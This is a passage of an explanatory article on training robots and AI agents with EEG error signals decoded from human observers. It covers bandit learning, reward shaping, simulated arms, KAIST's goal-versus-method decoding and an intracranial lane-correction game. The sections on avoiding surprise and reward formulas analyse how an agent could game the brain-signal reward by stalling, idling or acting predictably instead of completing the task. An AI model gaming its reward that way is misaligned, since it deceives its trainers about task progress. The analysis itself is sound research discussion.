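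The researchers did not know when during a movement a person would recognise a mistake, so the decoder examined two overlapping 0.7-second windows of EEG, one starting 0.1 seconds before the movement and the other at its onset. The program received a reward of 1 if the decoder found no ErrP in either window, and 0 otherwise. Checking twice reduces the risk of rewarding a wrong action, but it also makes false alarms more likely.

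### How the program learns, round by round

The learning method is called a contextual bandit. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. "Contextual" means the best choice depends on the situation, which here is the gesture. Each round has one gesture, one action and one reward, and the action does not affect the next round.

The program has to balance using the action that has worked best so far against trying others that might be better. The researchers used an algorithm called LinUCB, which gives each action a score made up of its predicted reward and a bonus for uncertainty:

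score = θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

x is the list of numbers describing the gesture, and θ holds the weights learned for that action. A summarises the gestures to which the robot has responded with that action, and α sets how much the program explores. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

The formula becomes much simpler if the sensor identifies each gesture perfectly and the gestures have nothing in common. If the robot has tried an action n times after a particular gesture and earned a total reward of S, the score is

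score = S / (n + 1) + α / √(n + 1)

The example below follows one gesture that means "forward". It uses the settings from the group's later experiment, in which α was 1 and the reward was 1 without an ErrP and −0.25 with one. All three actions start with a score of 1.00, and the program breaks ties at random.

| Round | Scores before: left, right, forward | Action | Decoder's output | Reward | Action's new score |
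|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | Left (wrong) | ErrP | −0.25 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.58, 1.00, 1.00 | Right (wrong) | No ErrP (a miss) | 1 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.58, 1.21, 1.00 | Right (wrong) | ErrP | −0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.58, 0.83, 1.00 | Forward (correct) | No ErrP | 1 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.58, 0.83, 1.21 | Forward (correct) | No ErrP | 1 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 0.58, 0.83, 1.24 | Forward (correct) | ErrP (a false alarm) | −0.25 | 0.94 |
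| 7 | 0.58, 0.83, 0.94 | Forward (correct) | No ErrP | 1 | 1.00 |

In round 2, the decoder misses an error, so the program rewards a wrong action. The robot repeats the mistake in round 3, but this time the decoder detects it, and the action's score drops below that of the untried action. The false alarm in round 6 does less harm. It lowers the score for "forward", but that score is still the highest of the three, so the robot keeps moving forward.

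### What happened with a simulated and a real arm

Seven people controlled a simulated arm for 90 actions each, following instructions on a screen. A second group of seven, including two people from the first, controlled a real arm for 60 actions each and chose freely which gesture to make. All the decoding and learning happened live.

| | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected | 95% | 87% |
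| False alarm rate | 14% | 7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Range of balanced accuracy | 84–99% | 73–98% |
| Wrong actions per person | 9.6 of 90 | 4.9 of 60 |

A robot choosing at random would have been wrong in about 60 of 90 actions. The simulated arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session. For most people the number of mistakes levelled off by the middle of the session, but for one person the arm improved slowly and made 19 mistakes in all.

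The results look better than they would have if the robot had started from nothing. Before each session, the researchers gave the program three examples of every gesture, recorded from another person, with perfect feedback. Only one participant also tried the system without these examples, and the researchers describe the learning in that test as stable.

The detection rates for the real arm also rest on few mistakes. The arm made 34 across all seven people, between four and seven for each person. The decoder caught every mistake for five people, but only three of six for one and four of seven for another. The robot made the most mistakes with these two people, which fits the idea that misses slow learning, but one or two mistakes more or less would have changed the comparison.

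False alarms seemed to matter less. With the simulated arm, one person's decoder caught every error but also flagged 27 percent of correct actions as errors, and the arm still made only 6 mistakes in 90.

### Changing the meaning of a gesture

In principle, the person could give a gesture a new meaning and let the robot relearn it. The Bremen researchers mention this as an advantage of their method, but they did not test it. Judging by the simplified formula, relearning would probably be slow, because old rewards count as much as new ones. Suppose "forward" has earned a full reward 20 times after a gesture, and each alternative has failed once. If the gesture then comes to mean "left", the robot will wrongly move forward about 17 times before it tries anything else, even if the decoder detects every error.

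*Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) analysed sessions in which eight people began with three gestures and added a fourth, "upward", when they heard a tone, usually after 30 trials. In some sessions the program had a warm start, with a few examples of the first three gestures and perfect feedback. In others it had a cold start, with no examples.

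| Live results | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 12.6% | 31.8% |
| Errors detected | 71% | 63% |
| False alarm rate | 11% | 14% |
| Feedback that was wrong | 12.8% | 23.1% |

The robot learned quickly in one cold-start run of 120 trials, making 11 mistakes in the first 20 trials and only 4 in the other 100, even though the person added the new gesture partway through. The decoder missed one of those 15 mistakes. Across all the cold-start runs, mistakes fell significantly after the first third of the session despite the extra gesture. After a warm start, mistakes rose slightly when the gesture appeared, but not by a statistically significant amount.

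Kim and colleagues suggest that the robot was slower to try the new action after a warm start because the familiar ones already had high scores. A warm start still led to fewer mistakes overall. But everyone did the warm-start sessions first, because the researchers worried that a robot making many mistakes would frustrate people. Participants may have been more tired during the cold-start sessions, which could explain some of the poorer detection.

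Achanccaray and colleagues' review gives 87.2 percent as the highest average accuracy in the field, a figure that comes from the warm-start results. This is overall accuracy, and since the robot was right in 87.4 percent of its actions, a decoder that never reported an error would have scored slightly higher. The decoder was still useful for learning because it flagged 71 percent of wrong actions and only 11 percent of correct ones.

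### When the sensor misreads the hand

Even with perfect decoding of the brain's error signals, the robot can learn to link a gesture to the wrong action. In about 6 percent of trials, the sensor recorded the wrong gesture, for instance because a hand was out of range or someone had begun to close it without noticing.

Suppose a person signals "left", the sensor records "right", and the robot moves right. The person sees the mistake and produces an ErrP, which the decoder correctly detects. But the program recorded the gesture as "right", so it lowers the score of a correct pairing. If the decoder misses the ErrP, the two mistakes cancel out and the program learns the correct pairing.

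In one run, the sensor misread nine gestures. After six of them, the decoder detected the person's ErrP and so penalised a correct pairing of gesture and action. After two others, the decoder missed the ErrP, which cancelled the effect of the sensor's mistake. In the remaining trial, the action was wrong for both the real gesture and the recorded one, so the penalty was appropriate.

### Are misses worse than false alarms?

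Kim and colleagues conclude that misses are more damaging than false alarms, especially after a cold start. Runs with more misses tended to have more wrong actions, with a correlation of 0.93 for cold starts and 0.72 for warm starts (1 would be a perfect correlation). For false alarms, the correlations were −0.17 and 0.45.

Those figures overstate the difference. A miss can happen only when the robot makes a mistake, so a run with more mistakes has more opportunities for misses even if the decoder is no worse. The rates are a fairer comparison:

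| Correlation with the robot's wrong actions | Cold start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors missed | 0.71 | 0.21 (not significant) |
| False alarm rate | 0.49 | 0.58 |

By this measure, misses mattered more after a cold start, but after a warm start the false alarm rate better predicted how well the robot learned. This fits how the algorithm works. If it starts with no knowledge, it can settle on the wrong action when an early mistake is rewarded. Once it has found the correct action, the main risk is that false alarms will push it to try something else. The exact values are uncertain because the data came from only eight people, with several runs each.

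### Why learning tolerates wrong feedback

As in the error budget for overrides, let t be the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Let R be the reward when the decoder finds no ErrP and P the lower reward when it finds one. On average,

reward for a correct action = R − f(R − P)

reward for a wrong action = R − t(R − P)

The difference is (R − P)(t − f), so the correct action receives more reward whenever t is greater than f. This condition doesn't depend on the robot's error rate, so a decoder too inaccurate to be useful for overriding the robot can still train it.

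The drawback is the number of repetitions. Suppose the program tries a correct and a wrong action n times each. For the difference between their average rewards to be twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from chance,

n ≈ 4 × [t(1 − t) + f(1 − f)] / (t − f)²

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Tries of each action |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 or 2 |
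| 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 70% | 30% | 11 |
| 60% | 40% | 48 |
| 54% | 46% | 310 |

The last row uses the estimated rates from the Baxter drilling experiment. A decoder that weak could in theory train a robot, but few people would sit through 310 wrong movements for each action the robot had to rule out. The table gives only a rough guide, because a real program shifts towards the better action before the evidence is conclusive.

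Schiatti and colleagues, whose work Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues review, found a similar but weaker effect when they simulated a robot navigating a grid. The robot reached its target in 3 to 5 steps with perfect detection, 7 at 80 percent accuracy and 15 at 60 percent. In live tests with eight people, detection was only about 60 percent accurate, and 60 to 80 percent of the robot's steps were correct.

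The formula assumes that wrong feedback is random and averages out over many trials. If the decoder keeps missing the same mistake, more repetition only reinforces it. In one cold-start run, the decoder missed so many errors that the robot hardly learned anything. Kim and colleagues suggest that when a robot repeatedly responds to a gesture with the same wrong movement, the person may come to expect it, which could weaken the ErrP. They did not test this, though the surprise theory predicts it. If they are right, feedback could be least reliable for the mistakes the robot makes most consistently.

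### When the person and the robot both adapt

In the gesture experiments, the person decided what was correct and the robot had to learn it. *Human-agent co-adaptation using error-related potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) studied a situation with no correct answer set in advance. NAO, a small humanoid robot, secretly chose one of three objects, then looked at the objects and the person. The person had to guess which object it had chosen, without being told what to look for.

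When the person found out that a guess was wrong, their brain produced an ErrP. The program treated the ErrP as a reward of −1 and changed the probabilities of where the robot would look next time. Meanwhile, the person was forming ideas about what the robot's gaze meant. The person and the robot could succeed only by settling on the same code.

Achanccaray and colleagues report a study of 13 people in which the decoder was right 81.8 percent of the time in live use. Correct guesses rose from 33 percent, which is chance with three objects, to between 70 and 90 percent within 10 to 40 trials. People also needed to see 15 to 27 percent fewer gazes before guessing.

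Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues report that the robot developed two gaze patterns that nobody had programmed. In some runs it mostly looked at the chosen object, and in others it looked back and forth between that object and the person. The robot must have done some of the learning, because no one could consistently beat chance if its gaze had nothing to do with its choice. But the rise in correct guesses does not show how much, since a person who worked out an unusual pattern could also guess better.

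Adaptation was generally better when decoding was better, but some pairs failed to reach an understanding even though the decoder was more than 75 percent accurate. Ehrlich and Cheng suggest that low attention or motivation, or the robot's learning speed, may have been responsible. They had set the program to change quickly so that it could keep up with a person who switched strategy, but it could also quickly unlearn a gaze pattern that was working. Each run lasted only 50 rounds, too few to tell whether the successful pairs would have kept their code.

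## Training AI agents on decoded human disagreement

The robots in the gesture experiments chose among three or four actions and received feedback on each one. An arm that has to carry a can across a cluttered table makes hundreds of small movements, and its program may get no feedback on them until the end. Several groups have tried to provide feedback during the task with decoded ErrPs, which they usually add to a reward that the robot already gets for the task.

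### Why rewarding only success makes learning slow

The simplest reward is a number for finishing the task, perhaps with a penalty for hitting something. Engineers call this a sparse reward because most actions earn nothing. A program that starts by moving at random has to succeed by luck before it has a success to learn from. Suppose a task consists of ten choices in a row, each with two options, and only one sequence works. The chance of hitting on that sequence is

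1 / 2¹⁰ = 1 / 1,024

so the robot would need about a thousand attempts to earn its first reward. The failures teach it very little, because a failed attempt doesn't reveal which of the ten choices was wrong.

Judging every choice splits this problem into ten small ones. By the rule of thumb for noisy rewards, an agent would need about 11 tries of each option even with a poor decoder, one with a detection rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 30 percent. With two options per choice, that is about 220 judged actions in all.

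Engineers can also write a dense reward, which scores every step, for example by how close the arm stays to a good path. This takes expertise and a lot of tuning, and a reward written for one task rarely suits another. ErrPs are an attractive substitute because a viewer can notice a bad movement without having a formula for scoring it.

### Adding the decoder's output to the reward

The general form is

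total reward = task reward − w × p

where p is the decoder's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the viewer noticed an error. The weight w sets how much that estimate counts. With w = 0.3, an action with an error probability of 90 percent costs 0.27, and one with an error probability of 10 percent costs 0.03.

Many earlier systems first converted p into a yes or a no, which discards information. With a threshold of 0.5, outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same penalty, while 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite treatment. If the program uses p itself, a doubtful reading changes the reward only a little.

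Two 2025 papers from Korea University use versions of this formula. Suzie Kim, the first author of both, is a different Kim from the one in the Bremen gesture experiments. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, combine the task reward with

1 − p

and Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, add

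α × (0.5 − p)

Both versions match the general form except for an added constant. If the first version is a sum, w is 1 and every step earns a bonus of 1. In the second, w is α and the bonus is α/2, so an output of one half, which favours neither answer, adds nothing.

The constant makes no difference if every attempt lasts the same number of steps. But if an attempt ends when the robot succeeds, a bonus for each step rewards delay. Under the first version, an arm that hovered harmlessly, with p around 0.3, would earn 0.7 per step, or 350 over 500 steps, and would stop earning it once it finished the task. Kim, Shin and Lee describe attempts of 1,000 steps each, so the problem probably did not arise in their experiment, but it could if someone reused the formula for a different task.

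### Collecting people's reactions before training begins

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology took an earlier step towards harder tasks in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020). They criticised previous studies for calibrating the decoder on the same task that the program then had to learn. Calibration requires someone to label each action as right or wrong, and anyone who can do that already knows the answer the program is supposed to find. They also considered it impractical for a person to react to every action in a task with many possible situations.

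Five people silently watched a program play three computer games while an electrode cap recorded their EEG. In Wobble, a cursor moved left or right along a row of 20 squares towards a target at most three squares away. In Catch, a cart moved sideways to catch a falling egg on a ten-by-ten grid. In Maze, the program had to reach a fixed target on a grid of the same size, and the only reward came from winning or losing. The program acted every 1.5 seconds, and each person spent less than 15 minutes on each game.

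The researchers trained the decoder on one game and used it unchanged on another. They reasoned that ErrPs follow many kinds of error, whether a person sees, hears or feels them, so a decoder should not need examples from the new task. They could therefore calibrate it on a very simple game, where the right move is obvious, and decode reactions to a harder game that nobody had labelled.

To save the viewers' time, they collected the reactions before training. A search algorithm generated sample games, people watched them, and the decoder labelled the moves. From these labels, the researchers fitted a function Q, which gives every move in every situation a score. They assumed that a person playing well would choose a move with a probability that rises with its score. In its simplest form, the rule is

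P(move) = e^Q(move) / (sum of e^Q over all available moves)

If two moves have scores of 2 and 0, this player picks the first about 88 percent of the time. The remaining 12 percent allows for labels that contradict the scores, so a single decoder mistake shifts Q only slightly. The program then trained on the game's own reward plus an extra reward derived from Q, with no need for a human observer.

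With this method the program learned 2.25 times as fast and needed about 76 percent fewer human judgements. Only five people took part, but they reacted to the games the program was learning, unlike the people in the 2025 experiments. The method assumes that a viewer's judgement is a good guide to the best move, which is reasonable for a small maze, where a person can see the whole route, but less so for a jointed arm in a crowded space.

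### A simulated arm and twelve people who never saw it

Kim, Shin and Lee applied the idea to an arm in a physics simulation. The arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread.

The EEG came from a public dataset that Ehrlich and Cheng had recorded from 12 people as they watched a real robot that sometimes behaved unexpectedly, so nobody watched the simulated arm itself. For each person, Kim, Shin and Lee trained a decoder on the other eleven people's recordings, then replayed that person's recordings through it while the simulated arm was learning. The decoder classified between 70 and 90 percent of the recordings correctly for most people, but did only slightly better than chance for some.

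The researchers compared three rewards. The sparse reward covered success and collisions, and the dense reward added a hand-written score for following a good path. The third combined the sparse reward with the decoder's output. They trained the agent for 150,000 steps and repeated the training five times for each person and each reward.

| Success rate in simulation | First third of training | Middle third | Last third |
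|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Sparse reward plus decoded EEG | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| Dense reward | 6% | 25% | 54% |

The researchers call the result with EEG comparable to the one with the dense reward, but by the last third of training it was 15 points lower, and the arm still failed about six attempts in ten. Results varied so much between runs that the size of this gap is uncertain. The improvement over the sparse reward is much clearer, because the arm trained with that reward almost never succeeded.

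The decoded signal did not make the arm's route more direct. In the last third of training, the ideal path was 59 percent as long as the arm's actual path, compared with 60 percent for the sparse reward and 74 percent for the dense one. Kim, Shin and Lee explain that the goal was to follow people's preferences, such as leaving more room around obstacles, not to find the shortest route. But the people in the dataset had never seen these obstacles, so they could not have reacted to how close the arm came to them. The arm did stay somewhat closer to the ideal path than with the sparse reward, but the researchers had defined that path themselves.

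In December 2025, Korea University approved Suzie Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a fuller version of the July paper. Kim (2025) uses the same 12 recordings, simulated task and three rewards, so the thesis does not independently confirm the paper's results.

### How much the brain signal should count

Kim, Shin and Jang used the same dataset to test different values of the weight α. Their simulated arm had seven joints and had to carry an object past several obstacles to a fixed goal. Training lasted 250,000 steps, and the baseline again used a sparse reward for success and penalties for collisions.

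The last column of the table shows the average number of collisions divided by the success rate, a rough estimate of the arm's collisions per success.

| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions | Collisions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.54 | 11.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 | 13.1 |
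| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 | 13.3 |

Success was highest at a weight of 0.3. The researchers then repeated the training at this weight five times with each person's decoder. The arm learned faster than the baseline with nearly all 12 decoders, including some that were only moderately accurate.

At a weight of 0.5, the arm did worse than with no brain signal but had the fewest collisions, so it seems to have become too cautious to finish the task. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that the high weight amplified the noise in the decoder's output and favoured safe corrections over progress. They think this could be useful in risky settings. However, the arm had more collisions per success than the one trained without EEG, so the high weight was a poor choice if the task had to be completed.

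The researchers also conclude that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but collisions rose at 0.1 and 0.2 and fell only slightly at 0.3. The standard deviations, between 9 and 16, are several times the averages. A few very bad attempts probably account for most of the collisions, and differences this small could easily be chance.

A weight that works for one robot may not suit another, because its effect depends on the size of the task reward and the number of steps in an attempt. With α at 0.3 and an average p of 0.3, the brain signal adds 0.06 per step, or 6 over 100 steps and 60 over 1,000. If success is worth 10, the brain signal would add less than the task reward in the shorter attempt but six times as much in the longer one.

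### The problem of matching old recordings to new actions

The decoded errors can teach the simulated arm only if they coincide with its own mistakes. The people in the dataset had watched a different robot, so the program needed a way to match stretches of their EEG to the arm's movements. Both papers describe a stream of recordings aligned in time with the simulation, but their methods sections give no rule for matching a recording to a good or bad movement.

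If the recordings played in order, whatever the arm did, the decoder's output was unrelated to the arm's behaviour, and the higher success rates would need another explanation. Alternatively, the program may have played a recording of an error whenever the arm made a mistake. In that case it already had a rule for recognising mistakes, which the researchers could have used as a dense reward without any EEG. The experiments would still be informative about how well a complex arm can learn from feedback that is wrong as often as a real decoder's, but they would not show that a person watching the arm could give it useful guidance.

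*Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) separates the question of whether EEG improves a system's decision from whether the improvement depends on using the EEG recorded for that event. It also notes that EEG can improve decisions on average without helping in every case. A good check for the simulated arm would be to repeat the training with the recordings in random order. If the arm learned just as well, the gains could not have come from the people's reactions.

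A live version would face a different problem, because a single training run has too many actions for a person to judge. At the pace of Xu and colleagues' games, one action every 1.5 seconds, a viewer would need about 62 hours to judge 150,000 steps and 104 hours to judge 250,000. A person could therefore judge only a small sample of the arm's movements, and the program would have to generalise from those.

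*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* describes one way to generalise, with a model that predicts the brain's response from images. The researchers recorded people driving in a virtual-reality simulator behind a car that braked without warning, and used data from 20 of them. When the car braked, the drivers' EEG often showed a positive peak, which commonly follows surprising events. Unlike an ErrP, which follows a mistake, this peak is a response to a hazard on the road.

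A small neural network learned to predict from pictures of the scene whether this response would be strong. Another program then learned to control a simulated car's brakes and accelerator, and lost reward whenever the network predicted a strong response. Because the network's predictions replaced measurements from the drivers, no one had to wear an electrode cap during this training, however long it lasted. The researchers report that the penalty helped the car avoid collisions.

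### Avoiding surprise instead of doing the task

In the driving task, surprise is a fairly good sign of danger, because the surprising event is a car braking hard just ahead. In other tasks, an event may be surprising without being an error, or an error may be expected. If the ErrP partly reflects surprise, as one of the main theories holds, a program that tries to avoid ErrPs would receive the wrong reward in two of the four cases below.

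| | The viewer expected the action | The viewer did not expect the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The action was good** | Little or no penalty | A penalty for a good action |
| **The action was bad** | Little or no penalty for a bad action | A penalty |

A robot could lose reward for grasping a cup in a quicker but odd-looking way. If the brain signal counted for enough of the reward, the robot would learn to do what people expect.

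Doing nothing may be the most predictable behaviour of all. A robot that stands still also produces no sudden event for an ErrP to follow, so a viewer could be thoroughly dissatisfied without the decoder registering much. Suppose that E is the sum of the decoder's outputs over an attempt, q is the chance that the attempt succeeds and S is the reward for success. If the robot can either try the task or wait for the same length of time, waiting earns more when

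w × (E when trying − E when waiting) > q × S

Suppose the decoder judges 20 moments in each attempt, and its output averages 0.35 while the robot works and 0.15 while it waits. The outputs add up to 7 for working and 3 for waiting. If the robot would succeed 80 percent of the time by working, and success is worth 1, waiting becomes the better choice when the penalty weight on the decoder's output is above 0.2. Part of the difference in output could come from false alarms, so even a robot that made no mistakes might end up waiting.

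Kim, Shin and Jang's results fit this pattern, since the arm trained with the most weight on the extra reward succeeded least and collided least. The results are evidence that too much weight on that reward can make a robot worse at its task. But they cannot show that the arm was avoiding human surprise, because no human saw what it did. To test that, people would have to watch a robot that sometimes does the right thing in an unexpected way and sometimes repeats a familiar mistake. The researchers would also have to measure success separately from the ErrPs, to check whether the robot was improving at the task or only becoming more predictable.

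There are ways to limit the risk. The driving program's reward includes separate terms for collisions, idling and the distance to the car in front, so its designers can make standing still expensive. Xu and colleagues mention another approach, called potential-based reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. It gives each situation a value Φ, and the extra reward for a step is the change in that value. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the extra rewards over a whole attempt add up to

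Φ(at the end) − Φ(at the start)

A detour earns no extra reward, because the robot loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The decoder's outputs do not cancel in this way, so the formulas in the two Korea University papers don't rule out extra reward for a detour. However, Xu and colleagues note that someone normally has to specify Φ in advance, which takes the kind of expert knowledge that ErrPs were meant to replace.

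A simpler option would be to reduce w gradually to zero during training. People's reactions would help the robot find its first successes, and the task reward alone would determine its final behavior. This would work only if the task reward covered everything people cared about. A robot that had learned from viewers to keep its distance from a vase could lose the habit once their reactions no longer affected its training.

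### Telling a wrong goal from a wrong method

Researchers could also decode more from the brain than a single probability of error. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes training AI models on human brain data, notes that several studies have guided robots with error and reward signals from EEG. It finds little work that uses more complex judgements, even though brain research suggests that some regions also track how well a person's current rule is working and how confident they are in it.

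In September 2026, KAIST, a South Korean university, announced Neural Value Alignment, a system that tries to distinguish two kinds of disagreement. Its researchers developed the system with Microsoft Research Asia. The paper describing it, *Neural Value Alignment: Human–AI Collaboration Under Goal–Action Ambiguity*, appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in August. Its first author is Xin Xu, a doctoral student who works with Sang Wan Lee. Lee's Brain x Machine Intelligence Lab also lists conference papers on the same idea from 2024 and 2025.

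The system is meant for situations where an AI cannot tell from someone's behaviour what they want. A person who picks up a cup may intend to drink from it or hand it to someone else. A thirsty person may reach for the cup, pick up a bottle or ask for a drink. So the AI can misjudge the goal, or pursue the right goal in a way the person did not expect.

The researchers link each kind of mistake to a different brain response. The person's brain produces a reward prediction error when the AI has misunderstood the goal, and a state prediction error when the goal is right but the method is not what the person expected. The researchers recorded EEG from people who watched an AI perform tasks, and found different patterns for the two errors and a third when both occurred together. A deep learning program then learned to tell the patterns apart. After a state prediction error, the AI keeps its goal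 and changes its method. After a reward prediction error, it looks for a different goal.

Distinguishing a wrong goal from a wrong method could speed up learning. Suppose there are four possible goals and three ways of pursuing each, which makes 12 combinations, and the first one the AI tries is wrong. An ordinary ErrP rules out that combination and leaves 11. A signal that the goal is wrong rules out all three ways of pursuing it and leaves nine. A signal that the goal is right but the method is wrong leaves only two. But if a decoding error led the AI to mistake a wrong goal for a wrong method, it would discard every correct combination.

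KAIST reports that the AI adapted faster than existing methods when a person's goal suddenly changed or when some of the brain feedback was missing. A version that used both signals also did better than versions that used only one signal or only the person's behaviour. These results come from simulations, so they do not show that a person wearing an EEG cap can steer a working robot this way. The EEG recordings do show that people's brains respond differently to the two kinds of mistake. KAIST's announcement describes the system as working in real time but does not give the number of participants or the decoder's accuracy.

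The system would reduce the surprise problem but not remove it. A robot that pursued the right goal in an unusual way would keep that goal despite the viewer's surprise. But it would still change its method, even if the original was better than the one the viewer expected.

### Labelling robot training data with brain signals

Encord, which produces training data for AI, and the neurotechnology company Zander Labs are testing whether EEG could help at an earlier stage, when people record examples for robots to learn from. TechCrunch visited the trial in July 2026, and other outlets retold its report. According to Сизов (2026), in *Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ*, the trial takes place in Encord's warehouse in San Leandro, California, where an Encord worker pulls wooden blocks from a Jenga tower while wearing a Zander Labs headset with a camera and EEG sensors. Zander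 Labs planned to seek American partners in robotics and other fields during 2026.

The aim is to mark the most important moments in a recording. PCWPlus' *Agyhullámok segítségével tanítanák és tennék ügyesebbé a robotokat* gives the example of a tower that begins to tilt. The worker may realise something is wrong well before the tower falls, and the brain's response could show which movement caused the trouble. Video alone shows the collapse more clearly than the mistake that led to it. The companies also hope to detect surprise, intention and concentration. High concentration might indicate when a robot should switch from a fast, simple model to a slower, more capable one.

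Unlike in the experiments with live robots, the worker here reacts to their own mistake and not to a machine's, so the response should resemble the one that psychologists first studied in people pressing the wrong key. The worker is also moving their hands and head, which adds muscle activity to the EEG. But a program can analyse the recording afterwards, using the EEG from well after each event, and a false alarm mislabels a video clip instead of stopping a robot.

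Even a mediocre decoder could help if people checked its labels. Suppose one clip in 20 contains a mistake, and the decoder detects 70 percent of mistakes with a false alarm rate of 13.2 percent, as in the live test at Graz. It would flag about 16 percent of the clips. Nearly four in five of those would be false alarms, but a reviewer who watched only the flagged clips would find 70 percent of the mistakes in about a sixth of the time needed to watch every clip.

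The commercial argument depends on the high cost of robot data. Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but someone has to perform and record the movements that a robot needs. *脑电波会成为物理AI的下一个突破口吗？* (钟, 2026) reports an estimate by Vineeth Velmurugan, Encord's head of robot learning, that densely labelled recordings are worth 100 times as much as ordinary first-person video for training a specific task but cost only 20 times as much to make, which would make them five times better value. But the estimate refers to detailed descriptions of physical actions, such as a right hand tightening a bolt. The trial is supposed to find out how much EEG would add to such descriptions.

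Encord plans to build a small dataset with EEG labels, test it on its customers' robot models and collect much more only if the robots measurably improve. As of the July reports, there was no evidence that they would. The company has gone further with muscle signals, which it records with forearm sensors to track the hand when the camera cannot see the fingers. In October 2026, it released EMG-1, which it describes as the largest open dataset of muscle signals for training robots.

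## Reading error signals from inside the skull

All the robots described so far used brain signals recorded through the scalp. Fluid, bone and skin weaken and blur these signals. Fast oscillations are affected most, because they are small to begin with and muscle activity masks them, but electrodes inside the skull can detect them. *Cortical Topography of Error-Related High-Frequency Potentials During Erroneous Control* (Wilson, Sarma and colleagues, 2019) examined error signals at 70 to 100 cycles per second in three people with electrodes on the surface of the brain. Ferrez and Millán's scalp decoder used no frequencies above 10 cycles per second.

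If the scalp were the main obstacle, decoders with such recordings should be far more reliable than the ones that stopped and redirected Baxter.

### A car that changed lanes by mistake

Paul Weger and colleagues tested a live system of this kind in *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface*, a preprint from November 2025 that *Nature Communications* published a year later. Ten people with drug-resistant epilepsy took part while doctors monitored them with electrodes inside the brain. The doctors had chosen the electrode sites for treatment rather than for the experiment.

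The participants played a simple racing game in which closing a hand moved the car to another lane. The computer recognised the grasp from brain activity, and sometimes it changed lanes when the player did not want it to. After these mistakes, high-frequency activity emerged in the anterior insula, the front part of a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and spread to the prefrontal cortex. Some places in the insula responded to the error and others to feedback about the movement.

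A second decoder looked for this activity after each lane change. If it detected an error, the game returned the car to its original lane. This was an override, like the one in the first Baxter experiment.

### What the decoder achieved offline and in play

The highest accuracy that BCI, Decoded reports from the paper is 93 percent, for the anterior insula. An offline analysis produced this figure by pooling the recordings by brain region and testing one half-second window after another. It is the accuracy in the best window, so it overstates typical accuracy. The researchers also plotted each window at its midpoint, so a live decoder would get the same information a quarter of a second later than the chart suggests.

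For the live test, the researchers trained a separate decoder for each player on the first second of brain activity after a lane change. They set a cautious threshold to limit false alarms. According to BCI, Decoded, the decoders caught about 75 percent of unwanted lane changes and flagged about 5 percent of intended ones. At those rates, reversing the flagged lane changes reduces errors if more than 6.25 percent of all lane changes are unwanted.

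Only two of the ten people played with automatic reversal. Performance improved across their combined trials, and the researchers report that the players had less need to correct the car themselves. But the two players' results were unequal, and the combined gain could have come largely from one of them. The test is therefore good evidence that live reversal can work with implanted electrodes, but weak evidence about how many people it would help.

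### Why there was time to undo the mistake

A lane change is easy to reverse, and the obvious way to correct an unwanted command is to cancel it. The decoder also had time to act, because players had roughly three to four seconds to react to an obstacle and the decoder needed one second of brain activity. If the car moved into the wrong lane just as an obstacle appeared, the correction could arrive two or three seconds before a collision. If the car did so in the last second, the correction would have come too late.

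A three-second lockout followed each lane change. If it also applied to the player's own grasps, a player who noticed a mistake could not steer back by hand for most of the time available. Automatic reversal may therefore have looked more useful than it would in a game that allowed quick manual corrections.

Each lane change also gave the decoder a definite moment to examine, as the switch under Baxter's arm did. Weger and colleagues left out missed commands, in which the player grasps but the car doesn't move, because they could not reliably tell when these happened.

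A robot that moves continuously leaves less time to correct an error. In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) discuss a study of error correction with signals from the insula, apparently the one described above. They consider the method unsuitable for continuous control because the decoder learned from half-second windows taken about a second after the error began.

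The implant did not save much time over scalp electrodes, because the brain has to register the mistake before any electrode can record a response to it.

### A different signal, not only a clearer one

The insula lies too deep for scalp electrodes to record it well, so the decoder in the racing game may have used activity that scalp decoders hardly receive. Earlier recordings in epilepsy patients also point to an early role for this region. In *Direct Recordings from Human Anterior Insula Reveal its Leading Role*, patients sometimes had to cancel a response they were about to make. The researchers tested whether activity in one region helped predict later activity in another. After errors, the influence ran from the anterior insula to the anterior cingulate cortex and then to the presupplementary motor area, a nearby region involved in preparing movements. After correct responses, it ran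 the other way. Ossandon, Perrone-Bertolotti and colleagues (2020), in *Human Anterior Insula Encodes Performance Feedback and Relays Prediction Error*, likewise concluded that the insula passes information about unexpected outcomes to the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

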